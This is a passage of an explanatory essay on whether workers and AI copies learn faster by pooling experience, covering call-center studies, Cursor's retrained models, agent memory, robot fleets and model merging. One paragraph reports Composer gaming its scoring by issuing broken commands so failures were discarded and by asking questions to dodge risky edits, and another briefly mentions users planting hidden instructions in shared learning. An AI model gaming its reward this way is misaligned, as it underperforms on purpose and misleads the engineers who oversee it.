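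Forgetting may explain some of the slowdowns. One agent became abruptly slower after 102 days away. Another slowed even more after a break of only 18 days, but Gans and colleagues suspect the bank had moved this agent to a different type of call. They had no personnel records to check this.

Agents with equal time on the job also differed a lot. Twelve who started on the same day, at the same site and in the same kind of banking handled between 3.9 and 6.3 calls an hour after twelve weeks, averaging 5.0. If the slower ones could learn the fastest one's methods, the call center would improve without anyone having to invent new ones.

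### Sales agents who compared notes

*Workplace Knowledge Flows* (Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, 2020) reports a field experiment that tested whether agents at a sales call center could learn from each other in this way. Some agents had short meetings with a randomly chosen partner, in which the researchers encouraged them to talk about their sales techniques. Other pairs got a bonus for raising their joint sales, and a third group got both.

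Agents who sought advice in the meetings raised their sales by more than 15% on average. According to the published abstract of *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, the improvement lasted at least 20 weeks after the experiment ended. The bonus alone also raised sales, but only while the company was paying it. Adding the bonus to the meetings raised sales little more than the meetings alone did.

The agents with the bonus probably just tried harder for a while, whereas those with the meetings seem to have learned something. Agents whose partners were high performers gained the most, as one would expect if they were learning techniques from their partners. The pairing was random, so ambitious agents could not have picked the best partners for themselves.

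These agents already worked for the same company, yet they had benefited little from their colleagues' experience. Sandvik told Freeman News, in *Is working remotely an obstacle to knowledge exchange?*, that shared office space isn't always enough and that managers have to intervene deliberately. A transfer coefficient can therefore be low because nobody asks, and a few short meetings can raise it. The 15% gain is large compared with what practice achieves, since an agent on the bank's learning curve would need about three times as much experience to gain 15% in calls per hour.

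### An assistant trained on colleagues' chats

An AI system can spread techniques among workers without meetings. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents at a large software company. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small American businesses by chat. Beginning mainly in late 2020, the company gave some of them an AI assistant that suggested replies, which they could use or ignore, and linked to technical documents.

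The assistant's developer had taken a version of GPT, OpenAI's language model, and trained it further on the company's past chats. These were labeled with outcomes, such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took. The developer also marked which chats came from top performers so that the assistant would imitate those agents.

The number of problems that agents solved per hour rose by 15% on average, but the gain depended on who was using the assistant:

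| Agents | Change in problems solved per hour |
|---|---|
| Least skilled fifth | 36% more |
| Most skilled fifth | No gain, with slightly lower quality |
| Less than a month on the job | 0.7 more per hour |
| More than a year on the job | No gain, with slightly lower quality |

The company could train only a few agents at a time to use the assistant, so colleagues on the same team got it in different months. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare agents who had it with similar ones who did not yet. Managers chose the order, which could have biased the result, but a small pilot with random assignment gave similar gains. The company assigned chats by availability, so experienced agents did not automatically get the hard ones.

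New agents without the assistant took eight to ten months to go from solving about 1.8 problems an hour to 2.5. Those who had it from the start reached 2.5 in two months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid calling this a learning curve, because a new agent might improve just by copying its suggestions.

Outages helped to separate what agents had learned from the help the assistant gave them while it was running. During outages, agents who had used it for only a month were not much faster than before they got it. After three months, agents were faster even without it, but only if they had followed its suggestions closely from the start. The estimates are noisy because outages were rare and may have coincided with unusual chats. Still, some of the best agents' knowledge apparently passed into the model and from there to other agents.

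The assistant helped agents most with problems that were rare for them but not for the company. Among problems equally common across the company, it shortened chats by 15% for those an agent had met least often and by 10% for those the agent had met most often. Pooling should have this effect, because a problem that one agent sees once a year may come up every day somewhere in the company.

But the pooled data had gaps. Two topics made up half of all chats, and the 16 most common made up over 90%. Time savings were largest for moderately rare topics, at 14%, and fell to 11% for the rarest, where the model may have had too few examples. The assistant was designed to make no suggestions when it lacked training data, and 30–40% of chats got none even when it was working normally.

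### Spreading best practice and exceeding it

A company can improve by spreading its best workers' methods to the rest, or by finding a better method than anyone there uses. Both raise average performance, but the first stops helping once everyone has caught up.

The chat assistant mostly did the first. The least skilled fifth of agents solved 36% more problems an hour, a gain of about 0.5. This implies that they went from roughly 1.4 to 1.9, close to the 1.97 that agents averaged before they got the assistant. The least skilled agents also began to write more like skilled ones, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this evidence only suggestive. The most skilled agents gained nothing, presumably because the assistant was suggesting methods they already used.

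The bank's twelve new agents give an idea of how much a company can gain by spreading best practice. If all of them had matched the fastest, the average would have risen by 26%. A larger company has more people to copy from, so its best agent is likely to be better. Suppose that agents' speeds follow a bell curve with the same relative spread as in this group:

| Number of agents | How much faster the best is than the average |
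|---|---|
| 12 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 51% |
| 1,000,000 | 76% |

Going from a thousand agents to a million would let everyone work only about 17% faster, whereas a thousandfold increase in experience on an 80% learning curve multiplies output per hour by nine. The bell curve may be wrong that far from the average, and some of the differences between agents may come from talent that nobody can copy. Even so, the novices' 36% gain mostly reflects how far behind they were, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the first step on a steep curve.

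Copies of an AI model have even less to gain in this way, since they start with identical abilities and have no top performer to imitate. Pooling can help them only to the extent that their work has taught them different things.

An assistant that combines different people's strengths can outperform each of them without any new method. Suppose one agent solves payroll problems in 30 minutes and login problems in 50, and another does the reverse. If the two kinds are equally common, each agent averages 40 minutes. An assistant that learned payroll from the first and logins from the second would average 30. Agents gained more on problems that were unfamiliar to them, which fits this idea. But if combined strengths explained the gains, top agents should also have gained on their weaker topics, and on average they did not gain.

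The assistant could in principle have learned things no agent had realized, because its training data included outcomes. For example, millions of messages, combined with records of which chats ended well, might show that a certain question helps. The study doesn't rule this out, because it measured agents using the assistant, not the assistant alone, and they followed only 38% of its suggestions on average. Top agents may have accepted adequate suggestions to save effort when they could have written something better.

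More data did not noticeably improve the assistant during the study. Agents who got it later started with a more recently updated version, but they gained about as much in their first month as earlier agents had. Most of the rollout took only a few months, so this is a weak test of how much a much larger pool of data would help.

Today's language models are far more capable than the one in the study, so a current assistant might well help experts too. That alone would not be evidence for pooling, because its answers might come from the model's general training rather than from the company's chats. To find out, the company could give some agents a model trained on its chats and others the same model without that training, then see whether top performers gained more from the trained version.

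An assistant that imitates experts also depends on them to keep producing good answers. At this company, top agents increasingly followed the assistant's suggestions, even though the quality of their chats fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no decline in the model during the study, but they warn that later versions could be worse at solving new problems if the best agents contribute fewer original answers. The company might then have to pay some top agents to work without the assistant.

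## What AI systems that learn from use have shown

The call center's assistant learned from chats that people had written. Some AI products now also learn from their own work, so there is some direct evidence on pooled AI learning, though much of it consists of companies' claims about products they sell.

### How deployed systems learn at the end of 2026

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* explains that most AI models in wide use still keep nothing from a conversation except the notes they write. Such notes have become common. According to Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, ChatGPT remembers details about its users, and Claude Code takes notes on their preferences and feedback. OpenAI's newest agents, called dots, run on its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI says that dots learn from feedback over time and have become better at remembering how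 a user likes to work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026). Such notes help the person they are about but don't improve the model for anyone else.

Lessons from use reach everyone mainly when a developer trains the model further. OpenAI says in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out, and in *Your year with ChatGPT* that the training data may include saved memories. But it doesn't train on business customers' data by default, so the pool leaves out most of the work AI does inside companies, which is the closest thing to an employee's experience.

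Agents that work for the same company can share notes. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, memory is a set of files that several agents can read and edit, and customers decide which agents may change which files. In May 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* introduced a feature called dreaming, a scheduled review of past sessions. It looks for patterns that a single agent can't detect, such as a mistake many agents make, and updates the notes. According to Claw Times, an Anthropic manager told VentureBeat that dreaming does not change the model itself.

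A few companies update weights much more often. Cursor, which makes programming tools, retrains two of its models on users' reactions. A startup called Trajectory lets companies retrain openly available models on feedback from their own work, and its customers include Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, according to Inc. Russia.

| System | What it learns from | Where the lesson goes | Who benefits |
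|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's memory | One user's conversations | Notes | That user |
| Further training of ChatGPT | Conversations of people who have not opted out | Weights | All users |
| Claude Managed Agents | One customer's sessions | Shared files | That customer's agents |
| Models retrained with Trajectory | Feedback on one customer's work | Weights | That customer |
| Cursor Tab | Which suggestions users accept | Weights, every 1.5 to 2 hours | All users |
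| Cursor's Composer | Users' responses to its work | Weights, as often as every five hours | All users |

Only the two Cursor models combine frequent updates with sharing lessons among all users, and both do programming, where feedback comes quickly. Most of the other lessons stay with a single customer, much as lessons in the pizza franchise stayed among stores with the same owner.

Cost is part of the reason. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* mentions that updating weights frequently, or separately for each user, is expensive and technically difficult. Training on something new can also damage what a model already knows, which researchers call catastrophic interference. The essay argues that this problem has shrunk a lot as models have grown but hasn't disappeared.

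### Models retrained every few hours

Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how Cursor Tab learns from programmers' reactions to its suggested edits. It uses reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes a model repeat actions that earned a high score. In a simplified version of the scoring, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. A suggestion with probability p of acceptance then has an expected score of

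0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

According to Jain, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and benefited mostly from seeing fewer bad ones. That makes the tool less distracting, but it is far from learning to do a programmer's job. It also took a lot of experience, about 33 million requests for each two-hour cycle.

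Cursor's Composer does larger programming tasks, such as editing files and running commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a repeated training cycle. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' sessions, turns the users' responses into scores, adjusts the weights, checks the new version for serious faults and releases it. The company compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives users different versions during the same period. With the improved version, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses took 10.3% less time.

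Cursor ran both versions at once, so the date can't explain the difference between them, as it might in many factory studies. But Cursor apparently had no control model given the same amount of extra training on other data, so the test can't show how much of the gain came from users' experience. Cursor may also have trained the model on the same reactions it then measured.

Small gains could add up quickly if Cursor can repeat them. Cutting dissatisfied replies by 3.13% every week for a year would leave 19% of the original number. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many updates produced the reported gain, or whether later updates helped less, so outsiders can't draw a learning curve from their figures.

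Cursor's method also doesn't use experience the way the learning-curve formula assumes. Both posts explain that the training works best on data from the current version of the model. After an update, the old responses come from a model no longer in use. Cursor therefore can't simply stockpile sessions, and more users mainly give it more data for each update, not proportionally more updates. The extra data makes each update less noisy, but with diminishing returns, because random noise in an average falls with the square root of the number of responses. A thousand times as many users would reduce the noise by a factor of about 32.

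Feedback may also become slower. Users currently respond to most of Composer's edits within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for several hours before anyone looks at the result. They think this feedback will be rarer but clearer, because users will be judging a finished job.

Engineers still have to monitor this automatic learning. Composer learned to deliberately issue a broken command when it was likely to fail a task, because Cursor discarded those cases and so never penalized them. Later it learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Without a correction, the model would have made fewer and fewer edits. Engineers noticed both problems and changed the scoring. Because all users get the same weights, bad habits can spread as fast as good ones.

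User feedback may not be the main reason Composer has improved. Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, which announced a later version, attributed its improvement to larger-scale training, more complex practice environments and new learning methods. That version started from the same openly available model as Composer 2, so a better starting model doesn't explain the improvement. The new methods might include learning from users, but the larger-scale training and more complex environments are deliberate engineering.

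### Notes that prevent repeated mistakes

The largest reported gains come from agents that keep notes. Rakuten says its agents make 97% fewer errors on their first attempt with Anthropic's memory feature. Harvey reports that, in its own tests, its agents completed about six times as many tasks with dreaming, another Anthropic feature. Anthropic published both figures to promote its products and gave no error counts or starting rates.

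Since a completion rate can't exceed 100%, Harvey's agents must have been completing less than about 17% of these tasks before. The agents remembered, among other things, ways around problems with particular file types. An agent that can't open a file may fail the whole job, so one short note could prevent many failures.

Rakuten's figure doesn't look like an ordinary learning curve either. Reducing errors by 97% on an 80% curve would take more than 15 doublings, or about 50,000 times as much experience. The figure is easier to explain if the agents kept running into a limited set of problems. If all the problems were equally common and one note fixed each of them, errors would fall by 97% once each problem had come up about 3.5 times on average. Such a gain would be valuable, but another thousand agents would be unlikely to repeat it because only 3% of the errors would be left to remove.

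Notes also help in controlled experiments, even when the models' weights stay fixed. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) describes a system that turns past attempts at computer tasks into a library of reusable procedures. With the same models and tasks, the system scored higher on average with the growing library than with an empty one in all four applications tested, though the size of the advantage varied. In GIMP, an image editor, the agents also retrieved procedures that came from other tasks.

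An agent that keeps trying may improve just because it has more chances to get lucky. *EdgeBench* (2026) checks for this by running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks in two ways, each for 12 hours per task. In one, the agent works continuously and keeps its files and feedback. In the other, it repeatedly starts from nothing, and only its best result counts. The agent that kept its experience did better on average. This is good evidence that experience itself causes improvement, since the model and total time were the same. But each agent stayed on one task, so the result doesn't show whether the lessons would help with other work or other agents.

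### Adding more learners

No AI developer appears to have published a curve showing how a deployed language model's performance changes with the number of pooled instances. Such a curve would be the most direct test of the claim about pooled learning, and so far only small experiments approximate it.

The closest study, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), describes up to 96 robots that practice the same task and send their attempts to one shared model, which then goes back to all of them. When a robot fails, the system takes up to three seconds of recording from just before the failure. It then searches successful attempts from across the fleet for similar moments, usually picks the ten most similar, and trains the model more heavily on what the robots did in those moments.

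On a multi-step phone-packaging task, the success rate rose from 79.2% before this learning to 98.3% after learning with 96 robots. The tests used two robots that had not contributed any training data, so the lessons carried over to new machines. Failures fell from 25 to 2, with 120 trials in each test. With so few failures left, the true failure rate after learning could plausibly be from well under 1% to about 6%.

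Larger fleets generally did better than smaller ones when each robot had the same amount of time to collect data. The phone-packaging figures don't measure the effect of fleet size, because they compare the model before and after learning, not one robot with 96. On an 80% curve, 96 robots would end up with about 23% of the failures that one robot would have after the same time. Telling whether the actual curve is steeper or flatter would require precise failure counts at several fleet sizes. Going from one robot to 96 is also fewer than seven doublings, whereas going from one copy to a million is about twenty.

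The method also seems better at spreading good performance than at discovering it. It trains the robots to do reliably what some of them have already done, so if every robot fails in some situation, they have nothing to copy unless one later succeeds by chance. People also had to teach the robots the tasks at the start, label each attempt as a success or failure, and set up the next one. The labeling and setup increase with the number of attempts, though they take less expertise than showing a robot what to do.

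Yamanaka, Miyashita and colleagues (2026) propose in *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* that language-model agents share a memory that keeps full records of what each agent did instead of short extracts. Agents usually save only what seemed useful for the task at hand, so they lose details that another agent might need for a different task. A shared memory would also gather more varied experience faster, so each agent would need less trial and error. Where the same action can have different results, an agent could draw on many records, since any single one may be misleading. Yamanaka and colleagues report that simple experiments support these ideas. The researchers work for Kioxia, a memory-chip maker that would benefit if AI systems stored more.

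The gains can level off as the number of agents grows. *EMR* (2026) tests a system in which several AI agents work on medical questions together and save what they learn. Accuracy rose most between a small and a moderate number of agents, then gradually stopped improving. But the agents also discussed each question, so some of the benefit may come from having more agents in the discussion, which would help even if they remembered nothing. The test used a small language model and one set of questions, and additional agents might have helped more on a harder set.

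Models can also rely too heavily on shared experience. In *Sharing is Caring* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning could use one another's attempts as well as their own. Those that shared scored higher than those that trained alone, but better selection may explain part of their advantage, since only the sharing models could pick from a large pool and discard uninformative attempts. When they relied heavily on the pool and contributed too little to it, its quality fell, and the models alternated between learning quickly and forgetting.

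### Lessons that suit only some users

A lesson from one customer's work may be useless or harmful to another customer. Pooling can help identify which lessons apply widely, because a fix that works in many places is probably general. *SkillClaw* (2026), a system that combines the sessions of many users' agents, is based on the idea that one user's experience is rarely enough to tell a general improvement from a fix for a local quirk. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026), SkillClaw tests proposed changes in users' own environments before distributing them.

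*FederatedSkill* (2026) argues that a single library is rarely best for everyone, because merging everything produces general advice that doesn't fit users with unusual needs. To keep sessions private, each user's agent works out its own lessons and uploads only the proposed additions, edits and deletions to a central server, which merges them. This could let companies pool some lessons without revealing their work, but a lesson can itself contain confidential information, such as a workaround for a client's unusual contract terms.

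Unchecked lessons cause problems for AI agents, as they did for the tire-cord factory. *CoMem* (2026) tests a system in which agents have both private notes and a shared pool, then removes one or the other. The results suggest that private notes matter more than immediately pooling unconfirmed lessons. The system also did worse when it changed its ratings of shared lessons too quickly, because single unusual results then had too much effect.

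One advantage of notes over weights is that a different model can read them. In *EpiCon* (2026), AI systems used a collection of lessons that another system had built. Across eleven tests, this raised scores by an average of 3.2 points when the underlying model was different and 4.2 points when the software around the model was different. The systems made these gains without any experience of their own, but further sharing did not help equally on every test.

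Older prediction systems had trouble with transfer as well. Bajari, Chernozhukov and others studied Amazon's demand forecasts in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (2019). The forecasts improved as Amazon gathered a longer sales record for each product, but improved little as it added more products. Language models may be much better at applying lessons across cases. Still, Amazon's experience shows that a developer can multiply its total data without getting much more of the kind that helps.

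### Whether the gains build on one another

Pooled learning would speed up progress only if earlier lessons made later ones easier to learn, as knowing algebra helps with calculus. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* identifies this as the area where language models are weakest. They can learn a new task from the text they are given, but there is no generally reliable way to carry that learning into later work. Notes and retrieved documents help, but a model can read only a limited number at once.

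Researchers are trying to move such lessons into the weights. In October 2026, Google Research described a method that gives a model a scheduled "sleep" phase, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*. The model holds new information in temporary components. During sleep it transfers this information to previously unused parameters, which avoids overwriting old knowledge, and then trains on examples it generates itself. When it learned several unfamiliar languages one after another, its performance on the earlier ones hardly fell, whereas models trained in the standard way forgot them. Google hasn't announced the method as part of a product.

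A system has to keep old lessons to build on them, but keeping them isn't enough. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports on a model that edited some of its own weights and raised its accuracy on math problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves. Every session began from the original weights, so the experiment couldn't show whether a second improvement would add to the first. To find out, researchers would have to start each session from the previous session's result and see whether the improvements grew, stayed the same or shrank.

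## Whether copying frees AI from the limits on organizations

Earlier lessons can help an AI system with later ones only if it retains them and can use them where the new work is. Firms have trouble with both, partly because so much of their knowledge is in people. An AI system's knowledge is in files, and Patel expects this difference to free AI from most of the limits on organizations.

### Where an AI system keeps a lesson

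An organization stores what it learns mainly in its people, tools and routines. The nearest equivalents in an AI system are its weights, its written memory, and its tools together with the software around the model. That software controls what the model reads before it starts, which programs it can run and what happens to its answers.

Suppose AI agents at an accounting firm keep misreading the dates on invoices from a supplier that writes the day before the month. The developer can train the model on corrected examples, which changes its weights. The agents can keep a note about the supplier, or an engineer can add a program that converts the dates before they reach the model. Like the tilted fixture at the car plant, the program prevents the mistake even if the model has no information about the supplier.

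Weights resemble an experienced worker's skill because they can hold knowledge that nobody has put into words. Notes resemble a manual, which helps only a reader who understands it. The surrounding software holds most of the routines. It can also replace knowledge of who knows what by sending each question to the agent that handled a similar one before.

A computer can copy all three exactly, but a lesson stored in one model's weights works only in that model.

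### The case for escape

In his essay on automated firms, Patel argues that a company with one excellent AI engineer could make a million copies of it, each with the original's judgment and unwritten skill. The company could afford to give that engineer the equivalent of several doctorates, because it would pay for the training once and use it in every copy. It could also copy whole teams that work well together, preserving what the members had learned about one another. Star analysts lost that kind of knowledge when they changed banks alone.

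Patel also quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why exceptional companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answers that companies are made of people, who aren't interchangeable parts. An AI firm could copy itself whole, and its owners could keep the versions that did best.

An older, technical argument comes from the neural-network pioneer Hinton. His *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023) distinguished knowledge that depends on one piece of hardware from knowledge that any suitable computer can run. When knowledge depends on its hardware, a learner has to imitate the expert, and "education is a slow and painful process". Identical digital agents, by contrast, can study thousands of different datasets and share what they learned by averaging.

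Suppose a thousand identical copies each calculate, from their own data, how their weights should change. The developer averages the changes and applies the result to every copy. Each copy has then learned from all the data, and the copies are still identical. In this case, their combined experience counts as that of one learner.

### Notes between beginners

Most agents currently pool what they learn by sharing notes, which is a much weaker method. *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) illustrates the problem with saxophone lessons. A student tries to play, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next student, who has never played either. When that student fails, the teacher improves the instructions. In his August 2026 essay, Patel adds that even an endless line of beginners could not write instructions that would let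 the next one play well on the first try.

Sharing weights would be like letting each student start with the previous student's trained brain and muscles. If each student took one lesson, the thousandth would start with the training from 999 lessons.

The newsletter Pathways AI makes a similar argument about office work. It cites research showing that even careful, structured interviews with experts usually miss most of their unwritten knowledge.

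The blogger TheZvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, doubts that the lessons are as hopeless as Patel says. An AI "student" can read hundreds of thousands of words of instructions, look up far more and write programs to do parts of the task. The teacher can also send in the same student, in the same state, as many times as necessary. TheZvi is confident that with enough work he could write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone. But the skill would be in the program, so his reply is better evidence that AIs can pass on skills through tools than through notes.

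The saxophone is also an extreme case, because the students start with no skill. A note that the hall has an echo is useful to someone who can already play, and in much office work a current language model is closer to that player than to a beginner. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect powerful AI to write down local knowledge that used to be tacit. If they are right, fewer lessons would have to be trained into a model's weights, but their paper presents an economic framework and does not measure how much AI can write down.

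Researchers can also build notes into a model's weights later through context distillation, which trains the model to give the same answers without a note that it gives with one. A system could collect notes during the day and train on them at night, but *What are the real problems of continual learning?* cautions that a model can't absorb every session this way.

Separate weights are also expensive to run. Patel estimates that one set of weights uses its chips efficiently only when handling more than about 2,400 requests at once. A large company could keep its own version of a model that busy, but a single user might need over 100 times as much computation per request. Small add-ons to a shared model could avoid much of this expense, if they can hold enough of what a small firm learns. Otherwise those lessons will probably stay in notes.

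### Limit by limit

| Limit on firms | Effect of copying | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Staff turnover | Removes it | The developer may replace the whole model |
| Fading skill | Weakens it | New training can damage old skills |
| Unwritten knowledge | Removes it for lessons in weights | Notes still leave things out |
| Unwilling sharers | Weakens it | Clients may forbid sharing |
| Recipients who cannot absorb | Weakens it | Copies that have diverged learn less from each other |
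| Unclear causes | Weakens it | Nobody knows how to adapt the method |
| Local context | Leaves it | The next workplace is different |
| Knowledge going out of date | Leaves it | Copies preserve obsolete lessons too |
| Slow or missing feedback | Leaves it | More copies don't bring results sooner |

Copying helps most with storage, because a saved set of weights doesn't lose knowledge through retirement or lack of practice. A model that keeps learning can still lose old skills, and it can also get worse at learning new ones (loss of plasticity). According to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, common training techniques greatly reduce loss of plasticity, and knowledge that a network seems to have forgotten is often still there and fairly easy to recover. If the knowledge is gone or hard to recover, the developer can return to an earlier version.

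Employees sometimes keep what they know to themselves because it gives them an advantage. Patel argues that an AI firm would not have workers pursuing goals of their own. This assumes that the developer has managed to train every copy to pursue the firm's goals. In Szulanski's survey of transfers within companies, the largest barrier was that recipients knew too little to absorb a practice. An exact copy would not face that barrier, because it has all the background knowledge of the original.

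A firm can copy an entire method without knowing why it works, as Intel does with its plants, and so can an AI developer. Knowing why matters again when the method fails or has to change. In a reply to Patel that TheZvi reprints, Greenblatt wrote that the AIs of mid-2025 were worse than people at judging their own work and learned less from each piece of feedback. People learn more from feedback partly by working out what caused a good or bad result. Greenblatt considered both gaps a matter of degree and thought they were shrinking.

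Patel's example of local context is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel objects that the model would have to be trained for the way this lab prepares its slides, then trained again for the next small task specific to the lab. A copy sent to a second lab would still be trained for the first lab's methods, like the duplicated analyst at the rival bank. Within the first lab, though, every copy would have the skill as soon as one did, whereas each new technician has to learn it.

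Copying an AI also copies its outdated knowledge, such as a tax rule that has since changed. A large pool of copies might notice the change sooner, since one of them would probably be among the first to have a filing rejected. But the pool would then have to find everything it had learned that depended on the old rule.

Slow feedback limits the number of rounds of learning. If a hiring policy takes a year to evaluate, a thousand copies can test a thousand policies in that year, but they can't start a better-informed second round until the year is over.

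So it is much safer to assume that AI copies will keep what they learn than that shipyards or ambulance companies will. Copying helps less with transfer between workplaces, because a lesson from one workplace may not apply in another, even if it is copied perfectly.

### When copies stop being identical

Hinton's averaging works for copies that update together. Copies that learn separately for days or weeks stop being identical, and combining them becomes harder.

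The simplest way to combine what the copies have learned is to average their weights. Suppose only one copy in a thousand has learned to handle a rare fault. Averaging shrinks that copy's weight changes to a thousandth of their size, so the merged model may not handle the fault at all. Averaging preserves lessons that most copies learned, but pooling matters least for those lessons. A developer can add the changes together instead, but then conflicting changes also add up.

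The conflicts tend to get worse the longer the copies train apart. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) compares models trained separately for 256 steps with models trained separately for 2,048. In the language tests, the longer training raised the separate models' average accuracy on their own tasks from 78.2% to 81.9%, but the merged model's accuracy fell by at least 2.4% with every merging method. Image models showed the same pattern. The largest language model in the size comparison had 3 billion weights, far fewer than a leading model today.

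Merging can also improve one skill at the expense of another, which *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a programming model, calls a see-saw effect. Each added model also tends to help less than the one before. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, found that the gains fall roughly as 1/k, where k is the number of models merged, and that the error approaches a floor set by the size of the underlying model. If the distance to the floor shrinks as 1/k, ten models remove 90% of it and a hundred remove 99%, so a million could add almost nothing more. However, the models in this study were specialists in different subjects, not a million copies gathering experience in one job.

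One way to address these problems is to merge the copies often, before they drift apart. Pathways AI describes giving every user an agent that learns and then repeatedly merging all the agents, and it says that merging often recovers much of the separate models' performance. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a comparison that found the same. However, *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) notes that merging works well for models that have stayed close but that its gains are less reliable for large language models.

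Developers can also prepare models for merging. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) adjusts specialist models so that they interfere with each other less. On a scale where 100 means matching the specialist in each subject, the best merges of five specialists averaged 102.9 in one model family and 104.6 in another. An average can hide a loss in one subject, since four scores of 110 and one of 80 would also average 104, but the result shows that merging doesn't have to reduce overall performance.

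Several recent models instead use distillation, in which one model learns from others. The model meant to combine the skills, called the student, attempts a task. The specialist for that kind of task then scores each piece of the student's text, and training moves the student toward what the specialist would have written. The KAT-Coder developers combined five specialists this way, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve. The Solar developers had the student practice because a student that only studies the specialists' good work never learns to recover from its own mistakes.

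This brings back some of the slow education that copying was supposed to avoid. The student has to practice, and each teacher uses computing power. The twelve Solar specialists were too large to keep on the chips together, so the system loaded one at a time. Teacher and student also have to be fairly similar. According to *No Pain, More Gain* (2026), a teacher's feedback becomes less effective or even unreliable as the two diverge.

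But a developer wouldn't need a million teachers. It could leave the copies' weights unchanged, collect records of their work and train one central model on all the records, as Cursor does with programmers' reactions. The central model could train on a rare case many times, so averaging would not dilute it. This comes closest to making many copies count as one learner, but no copy would learn through its weights during the working day, and the records would have to leave the client.

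### Clients who refuse and models that retire

Pathways AI expects security and privacy concerns to keep companies from merging their agents with other companies' agents. A company may also fear that sharing its methods would help its competitors. The newsletter claims that most businesses avoided Anthropic's Fable model because Anthropic kept their data for 30 days, even though the model was much more capable than existing models when it came out. It gives no figures, and it mentions cost as another reason for businesses to stay with older models.

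Patel replies that developers will offer rewards and threats. They might charge less to companies that allow training on their sessions and withhold the best model from those that refuse. Pathways AI suggests that companies could sell trained models or collections of notes, or that one owner could buy many firms and pool what their agents learn. Buying firms would extend the boundary of common ownership within which knowledge moved among the pizza stores, but would not remove that boundary.

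The pool can also be valuable when many companies don't share. On an 80% curve, if clients forbid sharing for 90% of a million copies, each of the remaining 100,000 still gets about 41 times as much done in an hour as a lone copy, compared with 85 times if the full million share. This assumes that the missing work resembles the rest. If all the hospitals refuse, for example, more experience from shops won't replace theirs.

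A model that learns from all its users could also pick up hidden instructions or harmful tendencies that some of them plant, and Patel asks how developers would prevent this. Checking lessons before sharing them would help, but it would also slow the sharing.

Even if copies of a model pool everything they learn, that learning may not outlast the model. A new model usually has different weights, so a developer can't just add the old model's learned changes to it. Firms mostly lose staff a few at a time, but replacing a model is more like the car plant losing its whole workforce overnight while keeping its notes and tools.

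Suppose a developer replaces its model every four months, and 90% of what the old one learned on the job carries over each time. About 73% would be left after a year, more than Benkard's 61% for Lockheed. If only 60% carried over, about 22% would be left, slightly less than at the ambulance companies.

The developer can raise that share by keeping the old records and training the new model on them, or by using the old model as a teacher. Notes carry over most easily. Pathways AI suggests companies may prefer them because Claude and ChatGPT can both use the same ones, but companies that rely on notes would then lose unwritten skill each time they change models. Some losses will be welcome. For example, a note telling agents to split long spreadsheets because they lose track would only slow down a successor that can keep track of them.

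### A group that agrees too soon

So far, faster and more complete sharing has looked like an advantage. A well-known simulation suggests that it can also make a group learn less. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, modeled an organization whose members learn from a shared code, meaning its official beliefs and procedures, while the code learns from them. It works as follows:

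1. Reality consists of 30 facts, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. Each of 50 members starts with a random belief about every fact, either +1, −1 or 0 for no opinion. The code starts with no opinions.
3. In each period, wherever the code has an opinion that differs from a member's, the member adopts it with probability p₁.
4. The code learns from members who are right about more facts than it is. If those who disagree with it on a fact outnumber those who agree by k, it switches to their view with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)^k.

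With p₂ at 0.5 and a margin of three, the code switches 87.5% of the time. Neither the code nor the members observe reality directly. The code copies better-informed members, including their mistakes, and the members copy the code.

Eventually everyone agrees with the code about everything, and learning stops, even if some of the shared beliefs are wrong. March averaged 80 runs for each setting and found that the final beliefs were more accurate when members conformed slowly, and most accurate when the code also learned quickly from them.

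Conforming quickly to the code helps members at first, because the code is usually more accurate than their own beliefs. But they also give up correct beliefs that aren't in the code yet. With p₁ at 0.9, a member who is right where the code is wrong has a 10% chance of still being right after one period and a 0.1% chance after three. With p₁ at 0.1, the chances are 90% and 73%.

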